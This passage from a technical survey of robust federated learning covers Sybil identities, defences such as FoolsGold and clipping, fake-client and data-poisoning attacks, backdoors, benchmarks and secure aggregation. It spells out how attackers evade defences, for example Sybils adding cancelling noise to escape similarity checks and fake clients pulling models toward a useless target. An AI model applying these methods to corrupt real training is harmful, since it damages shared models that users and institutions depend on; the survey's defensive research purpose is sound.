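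With very different data and a guess of 4, accuracy was unexpectedly higher with four attackers than with none. A likely explanation is that much of the trimming removed noise instead of honest values. Real attackers are unlikely to send noise that is so easy to trim, and attacks that stay within the honest spread would probably lower the accuracy in the bottom two rows.

### Which clients lose

Because a filter removes the clients furthest from the majority, accuracy falls most for people whose data few other clients hold, such as patients with a rare disease or speakers of a minority dialect. They may also have had the most to gain from a shared model, because one hospital alone has too few cases to train on. A single accuracy figure shows little of this loss. If the tenth hospital treats 1% of all patients, a model that fails every one of them loses at most one percentage point of overall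 accuracy. Measuring accuracy separately for each client would reveal the failure, but an attacker could report false results for its own data.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, raise a related problem. Existing defences typically remove suspicious clients and weight the rest equally, which can leave some labels underrepresented. They propose learning the weights together with the model:

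$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

where the weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most a chosen number of them may be above zero. Each training step needs two exchanges with the clients instead of one, though Parsa and colleagues report higher accuracy for the same total number of exchanges. They also report that the method beats existing defences, particularly when clients' data differ greatly and many clients are malicious.

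That evidence concerns overall accuracy, and the objective gives little reason to expect better treatment of unusual clients. For any fixed model, the weighted loss is smallest when the clients whose data the model already fits best get the largest permitted weights. An honest hospital whose data the model fits poorly has a high loss, so it is among the first to receive a weight of zero. Raising the weights of clients with high losses would favour that hospital and an attacker who reported a high loss equally.

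If ten hospitals train a model together and one sends an unusual update, somebody can call that hospital and ask about its patients. Nobody can do this when the updates come from thousands of anonymous phones, so the server's operators have to decide in advance how much unusual data from honest users they are willing to lose.

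## Sybil identities in federated learning

A robust aggregation rule tolerates Byzantine clients up to some share of the total. In a consortium of ten hospitals, anyone can check that the ten are separate institutions. A server that trains on anonymous phones receives only identities, and one person may control many of them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named this forging of multiple identities and examined when a system can prevent it.

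### Why separate identities don't prove separate parties

Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, which may store a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile. The extra copies give no protection if an attacker owns all the machines. He calls a real participant an "entity" and a name it presents to others an "identity". To learn whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on identities it has already accepted.

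A participant that tests identities itself must set a task that one entity couldn't do for two identities at once. For example, it could require a reply within a short time, ask each identity to store a large amount of random data, or set a computational puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the tester sends a random value, and the identity must find other values to combine with it so that a hash of the result ends in $n$ zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the tester can check the answer with a single hash.

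The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass as $\rho$ identities. If an old phone needs a minute to solve a puzzle, a machine 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute. The tester must also test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can pass once, free its resources and return under another name. If the test measures storage, the tester can avoid the need for simultaneous testing by repeatedly requesting samples of the stored data, but then the test permanently occupies most of each participant's storage.

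Vouching has similar problems. If $q$ accepted identities are enough to admit a new one, attackers who obtain $q$ identities can admit as many more as they like. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single weak machine can show a different identity to each group of $q$ participants, and each group then vouches for the one it tested. With 10,000 honest participants and $q = 100$, the machine obtains 100 identities.

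Douceur concludes that a large system without a central authority could prevent Sybil attacks only under unrealistic conditions, including nearly equal resources for all participants and tests coordinated across the whole system.

A federated server can act as the central authority, but it still needs a way to check that each party has only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. Some systems also rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the bodies that allocate those addresses. A proposed privacy feature of the IPv6 standard would have removed much of that protection without any change to the storage network itself.

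### Who is counted and what they send

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several clients, so the server counts it more than once. A Byzantine client may send the server anything, including false updates. One hacked phone that sends a false update is Byzantine without being a Sybil. Somebody who secretly runs 100 copies of the training program on the same data is a Sybil attacker even if every update is correct, because the server counts that data 100 times. An attacker who wants to corrupt the model usually does both, using extra identities to give false updates more weight.

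Every guarantee that requires $f < n/2$ takes $f$ as given. An attacker who can add identities at will can raise $f$ until the condition fails under any aggregation rule. These guarantees therefore depend on controlling who may join.

Suppose a hospital group enters ten sites in a consortium of 25 clients. If the group declares that it owns all ten, they are not Sybil identities, and it makes sense to keep them separate because each site has its own patients. But if the sites share an IT department, one intruder could make all ten Byzantine. An aggregation rule configured to tolerate five Byzantine clients would then fail, although only one organisation had been compromised. If the group instead registered the sites as ten unrelated hospitals to gain influence, they would be Sybil identities, even though each has real patients.

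A network of 10,000 hacked phones is a less clear case of a Sybil attack, because one party controls them all but each is a real device with a real owner. Douceur would count them as 10,000 faulty entities rather than one entity with 10,000 identities. This distinction doesn't affect the aggregation rule, because $f$ is the same either way, but it matters for admission because a check that each phone is genuine would exclude emulated phones and admit hacked ones.

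### How many fake devices fill a round

If an attacker adds $m$ fake devices to $H$ honest ones, its share of the population is $p = m/(H+m)$. To reach a share $p$, it needs

$$m = \frac{p}{1-p}\,H.$$

With 10,000 honest devices, 1,111 fake devices make up 10% of an average round, and 10,000 fake devices make up half. The share varies from round toround. The table shows how often a round includes at least one fake device, and how often at least half of its devices are fake, if the server samples devices uniformly at random. The guarantee no longer holds once half of a round is fake.

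| Fake devices beside 10,000 honest ones | Share of all devices | Rounds of 50 with at least one fake | Rounds of 10 at least half fake | Rounds of 50 at least half fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.9% | almost never | almost never |
| 1,111 | 10% | 99.5% | 0.16% | one in a trillion |
| 4,286 | 30% | nearly all | 15% | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 50% | nearly all | 62% | 56% |

If each round has 50 devices, at least one of ten fake devices appears in about 49 of 1,000 rounds. These few rounds may be enough to plant a backdoor if the server averages updates without a defense. If 10% of devices are fake and each round has ten devices, the attacker has about an 80% chance of supplying at least half the updates in at least one of 1,000 rounds. With 50 devices per round, this practically never happens.

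*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) claims that the probability of at least one round with a Byzantine majority grows exponentially with the number of rounds. More precisely, the probability of avoiding such a round shrinks exponentially. Long training with few clients per round eventually produces a Byzantine majority unless attackers are very rare.

### Surviving a round with a Byzantine majority

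A single round in which most of the sampled clients are Byzantine can undo all the training before it. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* with an attack they call shift-back. The Byzantine clients behave honestly until they have a majority in a round, then send the update that returns the model to its starting point. In the paper's test, 5 of 20 clients were Byzantine and the server sampled four per round. The attackers had a majority in only about one round in 31, but this kept the undefended model near its starting point.

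Their defence limits how much any round can change the server's estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, each sampled client reports how much its gradient changed between the previous model and the current one. The server shortens any reported change longer than a limit $\lambda$, combines the results with a robust rule, and adds them to its estimate $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \mathrm{Agg}\Big(\big\{\mathrm{clip}_\lambda\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w_{t+1}) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w_t)\big)\big\}_{i \in S_t}\Big), \qquad \lambda = 2L\,\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|.$$

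Here $L$ limits how fast an honest gradient can change, so honest reports computed on full datasets always stay within $\lambda$. Byzantine clients can send anything, but even if every client sampled in a round is Byzantine, the estimate moves by at most a fixed multiple of the model's last step. With small probability $p$, the server asks a much larger group for complete gradients and uses them to replace its estimate.

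Malinovsky and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds with step size $\gamma$, a model chosen at random from those produced during training satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat w)\|^2 \le \frac{2\Phi_0}{\gamma(K+1)} + \frac{4\hat D\,G^2}{p}.$$

The constant $\Phi_0$ depends on the starting point, and $\hat D$ grows with the share of attackers that the rule allows for. The first term vanishes with longer training, but the second does not, and it depends on $G^2$, the differences between honest clients' data.

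The proof has three limits. Byzantine clients must make up less than half of the population, so it offers no protection against someone who can add unlimited identities. The occasional large group must be big enough for the rule to tolerate every attacker at once. With 1,111 attackers and a rule that tolerates a quarter, the group needs 4,444 clients. Finally, the main theorem permits only small steps. For rounds of 50 among 11,111 devices, the recommended $p$ is at most 0.0045, and the largest permitted step is less than a four-thousandth of $1/L$, a standard step for gradient descent.

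In the 20-client test, where every client had the same data, the clipped method converged to the exact solution. For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues combined clipping with client momentum. They had no convergence proof for this version, but it withstood the shift-back attack on handwritten digits, while the same rules without clipping did not. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* argues that earlier methods that survive Byzantine-majority rounds require large batches or full gradients, which are inefficient for deep learning. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026), a dissertation by the 2023 paper's lead author, includes an analysis without full gradients but still lists realistic Byzantine robustness as future work.

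### FoolsGold

Another approach is to look for signs that several clients are working together, without assuming that most clients are honest. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, began with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit. One attacker who labelled 1s as 7s made the shared model misclassify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two Sybils doing the same raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two were enough because only one honest client had any 1s.

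Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that honest clients have different data and that Sybils pursue the same goal. Sybils' updates should therefore resemble each other more than honest updates do. In each round, the server

1. adds up all the updates that each client $i$ has ever sent, giving a history $H_i$,
2. computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, giving more weight to the parameters that most affect the output,
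3. finds each client's highest similarity to any other, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$,
4. multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ wherever $v_j > v_i$, a step called pardoning,
5. gives each client the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and
6. replaces each weight with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1.

It then multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model. The last step in calculating the weights pushes them towards 0 or 1. With $\kappa = 1$, a weight below 0.38 becomes 0 and one above 0.62 becomes 1. Without this step, many Sybils with small weights could have a large combined effect. When Fung and colleagues left it out, 990 Sybils overpowered ten honest clients.

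Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Honest client A has the kind of data the Sybils are attacking and a similarity of 0.7 to both, while honest client B has a similarity of 0.1 to every other client. Both Sybils get a weight of 0, and B gets 1. A would also get 0 without pardoning, but pardoning reduces its similarity to the Sybils from 0.7 to $0.7 \times 0.7/0.95 = 0.52$, which gives it a final weight of 0.46.

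FoolsGold stopped the attack by 990 Sybils, and the server didn't need to estimate how many there were. In tests on digits and faces with five Sybils and ten honest clients, the attack success rate stayed below 1% however the researchers divided the data. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils exceeded a third of the clients, even when the server knew their exact number. Most of these tests compared only the current round's updates, without update histories or parameter weights. Fung and colleagues tested histories and weights separately and found that histories mattered when small batches made the updates noisy.

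FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by the similarity of their updates and a lone attacker has no one to resemble. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker.

Sybils can also make their updates less alike. If two of them want to send the same harmful vector $a$, one can send $a + \zeta$ and the other $a - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is noise at right angles to $a$. The noise cancels in the sum, and the similarity becomes

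$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|\zeta\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|\zeta\|^2},$$

which is zero when the noise is as long as $a$. This defeated FoolsGold when the server compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most influential tenth or fewer, because the noise was mostly in parameters that hardly affected the output. At 1%, honest clients began to look alike and accuracy suffered.

A more patient attacker monitors the similarity between its own Sybils and sends harmful updates only while it is below a threshold. Fung and colleagues estimate that, with a strict threshold, this takes at least ten Sybils for each honest client whose data opposes the attack, compared with just over one without the defence. Needing the extra Sybils does little to stop an attacker if identities are very easy to create.

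FoolsGold can also reduce the influence of honest clients who resemble each other. The rescaling step helps if they all resemble each other equally, which may be why FoolsGold worked when Fung and colleagues gave every honest client the same mix of data. Unequal resemblance is more dangerous. Suppose nine ordinary hospitals have update histories with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a tenth, which treats a rare disease, has a similarity of zero to all of them. FoolsGold gives the nine a weight of 0 and the tenth a weight of 1, so the model learns only from the tenth. The median had the opposite fault and discarded the tenth hospital. An attacker acting alone could gain the tenth hospital's influence by sending updates unlike anyone else's.

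FoolsGold also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide. If FoolsGold uses update histories, the server must also recognise clients between rounds. The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to about 62 million for 11,111.

### Attacks with fake clients

Most attacks on federated learning assume that the attacker has taken over genuine clients and can use their data. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) instead consider an attacker who runs fake clients, for example with Android emulators. One computer can run several emulators. The fake clients have no real data and know only the models the server sends them.

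The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, such as one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t).$$

This pulls the shared model towards $w'$ in every round. Cao and Gong compared it with sending random noise and with reversing the model's last movement. Those attacks had little effect under robust aggregation rules, probably because they push the model in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out.

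The size of $\lambda$ hardly matters against a trimmed mean. As in the earlier seven-client example, the server discards the false values and also the most extreme honest values at the other end, which shifts the result. MPAF repeats this shift towards the same target in every round.

In the main experiments, 100 fake clients joined 1,000 genuine ones. Cao and Gong call this 10%, although the fakes are 9.1% of the total. On shopping records, MPAF lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%, even though the server knew how many clients were fake. The other two attacks lowered it by at most 4%. Against plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. On clothing images, combining the trimmed mean with norm clipping gave at best 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping.

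Sampling between 1% and 100% of clients per round made little difference to the attack's effect. Cao and Gong use this result to dispute the claim that sampling protects large systems. That claim assumed that attackers must compromise genuine devices and can do so for perhaps 0.01% of them. Cao and Gong's argument depends on the server admitting fake devices in bulk, which the experiments assumed without testing any real system's admission checks. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places the attack at the end of a range where the attacker needs the least knowledge and ability.

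Cao and Gong tested averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and clipping. All the fake clients send the same update, which helps them under Krum but should make them easy for FoolsGold to detect. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to vary the updates, as in the attacks above.

A 2025 attack gives Sybils invented data and lets them run the normal training program. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, assume that the attacker already controls some clients with real data and wants the model to read 1s as 7s. It first trains a target model $w^{\text{tar}}$ on data with those labels changed. It then takes genuine images of 7s and searches for changes $\delta_i$ that make training on them push the shared model towards the target:

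$$\min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\Big(w_t - w^{\text{tar}},\; \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; w_t)\Big).$$

The Sybils train on the altered images. As with other false data, a proof of correct computation would not expose them.

Zhu and colleagues report that this attack outperformed others in simulation. Their default setting had 50 original clients, 20 of them malicious, and each malicious client created five Sybils. The attacker controlled 120 of 150 identities, or 80%, and the server used a plain weighted average. The smallest attack they planned had two malicious clients and ten Sybils, which together made up 20% of all identities. The changes to the images also had no size limit. The method can supply many Sybils with data, but the experiments give little evidence of how well a robust aggregation rule or an inspection of the data would work against it.

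### Controlling who may join

The server can require participants to spend resources on each identity, or it can require evidence that different identities belong to different parties. The two options exclude different attackers and place different burdens on honest participants.

| Requirement | What an extra identity costs | Attackers who still get in | Burden on honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
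| An account | Another registration | Those who register or buy accounts in bulk | Small |
| Device attestation | A genuine device | Those with hacked phones or many cheap ones | Excludes unsupported devices |
| A computational puzzle | Computing time | Those with fast hardware | Time and battery |
| A stake or payment | Money | Those with enough money | Money, which may deter volunteers |
| Links to existing members | An honest member's trust | Those who deceive members | Needs an invitation or contacts |

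Accounts are the weakest of these if registration is free. Fung and colleagues assume that the attacker can get past account checks by creating accounts or taking over existing ones. In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a selection process in which clients bid for a place by promising computing power, bandwidth and data. These promises don't show that two bidders are different people, and a dishonest client can exaggerate them.

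Device attestation uses a secret key built into the hardware to prove that a message comes from a genuine device. Douceur notes that an early system of this kind relies on the manufacturer as the trusted authority. Attestation addresses the emulators in Cao and Gong's attack. If the server accepts one identity per device and the cheapest suitable phone costs \$50, 1,111 identities cost about \$56,000 instead of almost nothing. Attestation doesn't stop an attacker who has hacked other people's phones. As Fung and colleagues point out, a trusted program on secure hardware can also still train on false examples.

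A server can weight each client's influence by how much money it stakes. An attacker then gains nothing by splitting its money among ten identities, because its influence depends on its share of the total stake. Alternatively, the server can require a fixed deposit from each identity. At \$10 each, 10,000 fake identities tie up \$100,000, but the attacker gets the money back unless the server can identify misconduct. To do that, the server must distinguish false updates from unusual honest ones, which is the original problem.

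An attacker can create identities more easily than it can persuade honest people to connect to them, and methods based on social graphs use this difference. If the attacker has only a few links to honest members, those links limit its influence however many identities it creates. Fung and colleagues object that a federated server normally has no such graph and might have to invade participants' privacy to get one.

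The idea suits training without a server, in which each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) found that FoolsGold did poorly in this setting because each participant sees only its neighbours' models, which may not include two Sybils to compare. In their method, SybilWall, participants pass on information about models from further away, so that others can compare Sybils in different parts of the network. Attackers with fewer Sybils did better against SybilWall, so it made creating more identities less useful but did not make small attacks harmless. Werthenbach and Pouwelse also warn that admission controls often require an invitation or other effort from users, which can slow adoption.

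Projects that let volunteers train a large model together have the weakest control over membership, but their contributions may be easier to check than those in federated learning on private data. If a language model's training text is public, a coordinator can assign each participant a batch and later repeat some of the calculations. The coordinator must do this itself rather than compare two participants' answers for the same batch, because both participants might be Sybils, as in Douceur's storage networks. If it repeats one contribution in 100, chosen at random, an identity that always cheats will last about 100 contributions on average. The coordinator then has evidence for keeping the cheater's deposit, which makes the deposit a real deterrent. However, different processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the coordinator has to allow a small margin of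 error, which an attacker can exploit.

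## Robust aggregation in working federated systems

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker a large share of the clients, such as 10 of 50 in the XFED tests and 9 of 25 in the CRAFT tests. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the threat remains when attackers control only as many clients as they could plausibly obtain. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew a real system and perhaps had a reason to think well of it.

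### How many phones can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who takes over the training software and falsifies updates could control at most about 0.01% of the clients in a large phone-based system. Feeding false data to the normal software is easier, so an attacker who does only that might reach 0.1%. These figures come from surveys and from discussions among specialists at a Google workshop, not from measurements of real attacks.

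They support the estimates by arguing that controlling many phones takes money and skill. A suitable phone costs about \$25, and the attacker must then break its operating system's protections. Renting a network of hacked phones or compromising a popular app avoids buying the phones, but the attacker still has to evade anti-malware checks and keep up with an app whose training tasks change often. A team with those skills could make money more directly by stealing bank logins or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a share above 10%, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

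Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations. Researchers have assumed that attackers control up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones, or \$6.25 billion at \$25 each. A share of 0.01% would cost \$2.5 million. The cost depends on the number of phones, so the same share costs far less in a smaller system. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with as few as a thousand clients as realistic, and in a system that small, one phone is 0.1% of the clients. Their limits on the malicious share therefore suit the largest services much better than small ones.

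They also assume that the operator keeps out Sybil identities, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its admission checks before it uses federated learning. Cao and Gong dispute this assumption with their emulated-phone attack, described in the previous section.

Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss false updates as impractical in consortia of banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They tested only false data supplied by the members' customers, and this data had a negligible effect. Their experiments therefore do not test what one dishonest or hacked member could do.

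### Results with few attackers

The main tests covered untargeted attacks on models that recognise handwritten characters (FEMNIST), classify CIFAR-10 photographs and classify shopping records (Purchase). The false-data attacks flipped labels, with the number of flipped examples adjusted to suit the aggregation rule. The false-update attacks included three existing ones, among them "A little is enough", and a stronger one that the researchers designed. This new attack trains the model to increase its loss, then scales the resulting update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allows.

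The introduction of the paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging, in percent.

| Task | Clients (sampled per round) | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is a generous description of a ten-point loss, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for the loss. Its results section reports a loss on FEMNIST of about 2 points for false updates and 5 for false data. The smallest share of compromised clients, 0.01%, is also hard to interpret on the other two tasks, which have 1,000 clients each, because it equals only 0.1 clients.

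A bigger problem is that the reported accuracy is the highest the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, so a single malicious update ruins the model. On FEMNIST, 0.01% is about three clients, and at least one of them will be sampled in roughly nine runs out of ten. In those runs, the reported accuracy may be that of the model before the first malicious update. An operator who keeps old versions could go back to that model, but the attack would still have ruined the training run. Sampling gives even less protection over a long run on a large service. If 1,000 of ten million phones are malicious and each of 1,000 rounds samples 1,000 phones, the attacker can expect to send about 100 updates.

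The results for simple defences are more convincing. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than about one point. The loss mostly stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, clipping lost less than five points and the other two rules lost no accuracy. When attackers made up 10% of the FEMNIST clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping, although it is the only one of the two with an established guarantee.

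Clipping also takes little computation, about as much as averaging. Without an attack, it matched averaging's 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Krum reached only 46.9%. To defend against false data, an operator can limit how many examples each client may use. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 1% of clients malicious, false data did negligible damage even when each malicious client held 1,000 times the average amount of data.

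None of this covers backdoors. Wen and colleagues planted a lasting backdoor with about 100 of 20,000 contributions, despite clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study untargeted attacks partly because these affect every user and may go unnoticed, but an attacker who wants one particular mistake needs less influence.

*BadSampler* (2024), which presents a poisoning attack, accepts this criticism and states that its experiments keep to every practical limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests with so few attackers show little about the larger groups of attackers it sets out to study.

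### A benchmark with many attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They also varied whether clients had similar or dissimilar data and whether they ran one or several local training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round, so the benchmark is more like federated learning within a consortium than across users' phones.

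The table gives averages for ten of the aggregation methods, in percent. The first two columns show accuracy under eight attacks that falsify updates, mostly to ruin the model. The last two show how often seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, succeeded.

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, digits | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
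| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

On digits, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all preserved accuracy less well than plain averaging. Clipping helped preserve accuracy, which fits the findings of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but it hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks. Krum and its relatives were much better against targeted attacks. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips them to the median length and adds noise, did fairly well in all four columns.

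FLTrust preserved accuracy best, but the benchmark supplied its server with data from the same distribution as the clients', an advantage many operators lack. Even with this data, targeted attacks succeeded against it 46% of the time on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold's settings did not transfer to CIFAR-10, where its runs ended in errors.

Five defences kept average accuracy at about 80% or more under attacks on the updates when clients had similar data, but only FLTrust did when their data differed. The next best, DnC and clipping, averaged around 66%. More local training steps generally helped defences against false updates but made most targeted attacks stronger. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 of 50 clients in a further test on digits, Krum lost about 35 points of accuracy and FLAME about 20, while FLTrust and DnC each lost around one.

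Computing time varied even more. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, DnC 735 times and FoolsGold 1,634 times. DeepSight, which inspects the internal behaviour of each client's model, took 1.7 million times as long. These ratios come from a small digit classifier and would change with the model, but differences this large are a reason an operator might prefer clipping.

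Averages also make a defence look safer than it is. A rule that keeps 90% accuracy under seven attacks and 10% under the eighth averages 80%, though a real attacker would choose the eighth. The attack settings were fixed as well. "A little is enough" lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%, because its standard formula gave too small a shift. An attacker who tuned the shift to the task would probably do more damage.

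### When the server sees only a sum

All these defences require the server to examine each update. But an update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it, so federated systems may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

One way to build it uses random masks that cancel. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 2, 5 and 3. A and B agree on the random number 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 8. In each pair, the first client adds the number and the second subtracts it. The server receives $2+40+17=59$, $5-40+8=-27$ and $3-17-8=-22$, which add up to 10, the true total. (Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original.)

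The server can compute an average from the total of the clients' updates, but it can't apply most robust rules. Updates of 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as updates of 0, 0 and 3, but their medians are 1 and 0. If the other clients' updates add up to 7 and client C sends $-1{,}000$, the total becomes $-993$, and the server can tell that something is wrong but not which client caused it. The server also can't clip C's update. It can ask clients to clip their own, but a malicious client will ignore the request.

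A partial solution is to run secure aggregation separately in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages, much like bucketing. With 1,000 clients in 20 groups of 50, an attacker who controls 0.1% of clients contaminates about one group. An attacker who controls 1% contaminates about eight, and one who controls 2% contaminates about 13, a majority of the groups. Smaller groups make the system tolerant of more attackers but hide each client among fewer others.

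### Proving that an update is short

Clients can instead prove that they have clipped their updates. Each client sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that a statement about the update is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (2021) supports proofs for two kinds of limit. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the client proves that every entry lies within a fixed range. For an $\ell_2$ limit, it must also commit to the square of every entry and prove bounds on the squares, which requires considerably more computation and communication. The server can set the limit from public training data or from a median.

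A malicious client can still disrupt the protocol itself, for example by sending an invalid proof. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares how existing systems handle this. ACORN (Bell et al., 2023) has one version that only detects cheating and another that removes the cheater. EIFFeL (Chowdhury et al., 2022) can also remove cheaters, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

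| System | Communication rounds per aggregation | When a client cheats |
|---|---|---|
| *RoFL* | 6 | The aggregation stops |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | The aggregation stops |
| ACORN-robust | 9–13 with 1,000 clients | The server removes the client |
| EIFFeL | 4 | The server removes the client |
| Armadillo | 3 | The server removes the client |

If cheating stops the aggregation, one client that keeps cheating can block training without ever getting a false update into the model. The number of rounds matters because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one.

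Armadillo reduces the number of rounds by splitting the work into two layers. Each client encrypts its update under its own short key and divides that key among a committee of other clients (512 in the tests). The server adds up the encrypted updates, and the committee reveals only the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total. Each client also proves that it encrypted correctly and stayed within the norm limits. Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo computes the sum up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust, although they had to estimate ACORN-robust's client overhead because its designers never implemented it.

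Armadillo requires extra computation on the clients. On an Apple M4 processor, the proofs it adds to ACORN-robust's take half a second for an update of about 1,000 entries and seven seconds for 16,000, the largest size tested. Each entry in the tests was an integer from $-6$ to 6. Shejwalkar and colleagues' network for shopping records has about 718,000 parameters, 44 times as many as the largest update tested. Ma and colleagues intend Armadillo for small models on phones and similar devices, and consider large language models out of scope.

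A proven norm limit, like ordinary clipping, still lets through any false update within the limit, including attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates. If ten of 1,000 clients send updates of the maximum length $M$ in the same direction, they shift the average by $M/100$ in every round they join. The tests with few attackers suggest that this protection is enough against untargeted attacks on a very large service, but the benchmark suggests that it is often not enough against backdoors.

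### Robust rules on hidden updates

In principle, secure multi-party computation can apply any rule to hidden updates. Several parties each hold a share of every update that looks meaningless on its own, and they compute on the shares together. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) explains why this is slow for robust rules. A private comparison of two numbers has to do the same work whatever the numbers are, because stopping at the first digit that differs, as an ordinary program can, would reveal something about them. Sorting and medians need many such comparisons.

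Krum mainly computes distances between every pair of client updates. With 5,000 clients and the 718,000-parameter network, this means adding up about nine trillion squared differences. With ten hospitals, it means about 32 million, so the approach is far more realistic in a consortium. Even when computed privately, Krum would undermine that privacy because it outputs one client's complete update.

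Existing systems use different aggregation rules. BREA and ByzSecAgg use methods similar to Multi-Krum, PRFL adapts FLTrust, and ShieldFL compares the directions of updates under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. *SLVR* (2025) checks each update's length against a multiple of the median length. It then tests each client's model on validation data from other clients and compares its accuracy with the previous shared model's. The accuracy test can catch a damaging update even if its length is normal, but it is less likely to catch a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, unless some validation data contain the trigger.

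If the computing parties are separate servers, privacy also depends on the servers not colluding. Ma and colleagues doubt that one company can convincingly isolate its own servers from each other, and note that using outside servers adds engineering work and operational risk.

Trusted hardware avoids the need for slow cryptographic protocols. Clients send encrypted updates to a protected area of the server's processor, which decrypts them and can run any aggregation rule at close to normal speed, while the operator sees only the result. SEAR takes this approach. Clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the code inside the protected area, and any attack that defeats the chosen rule on an ordinary server still works.

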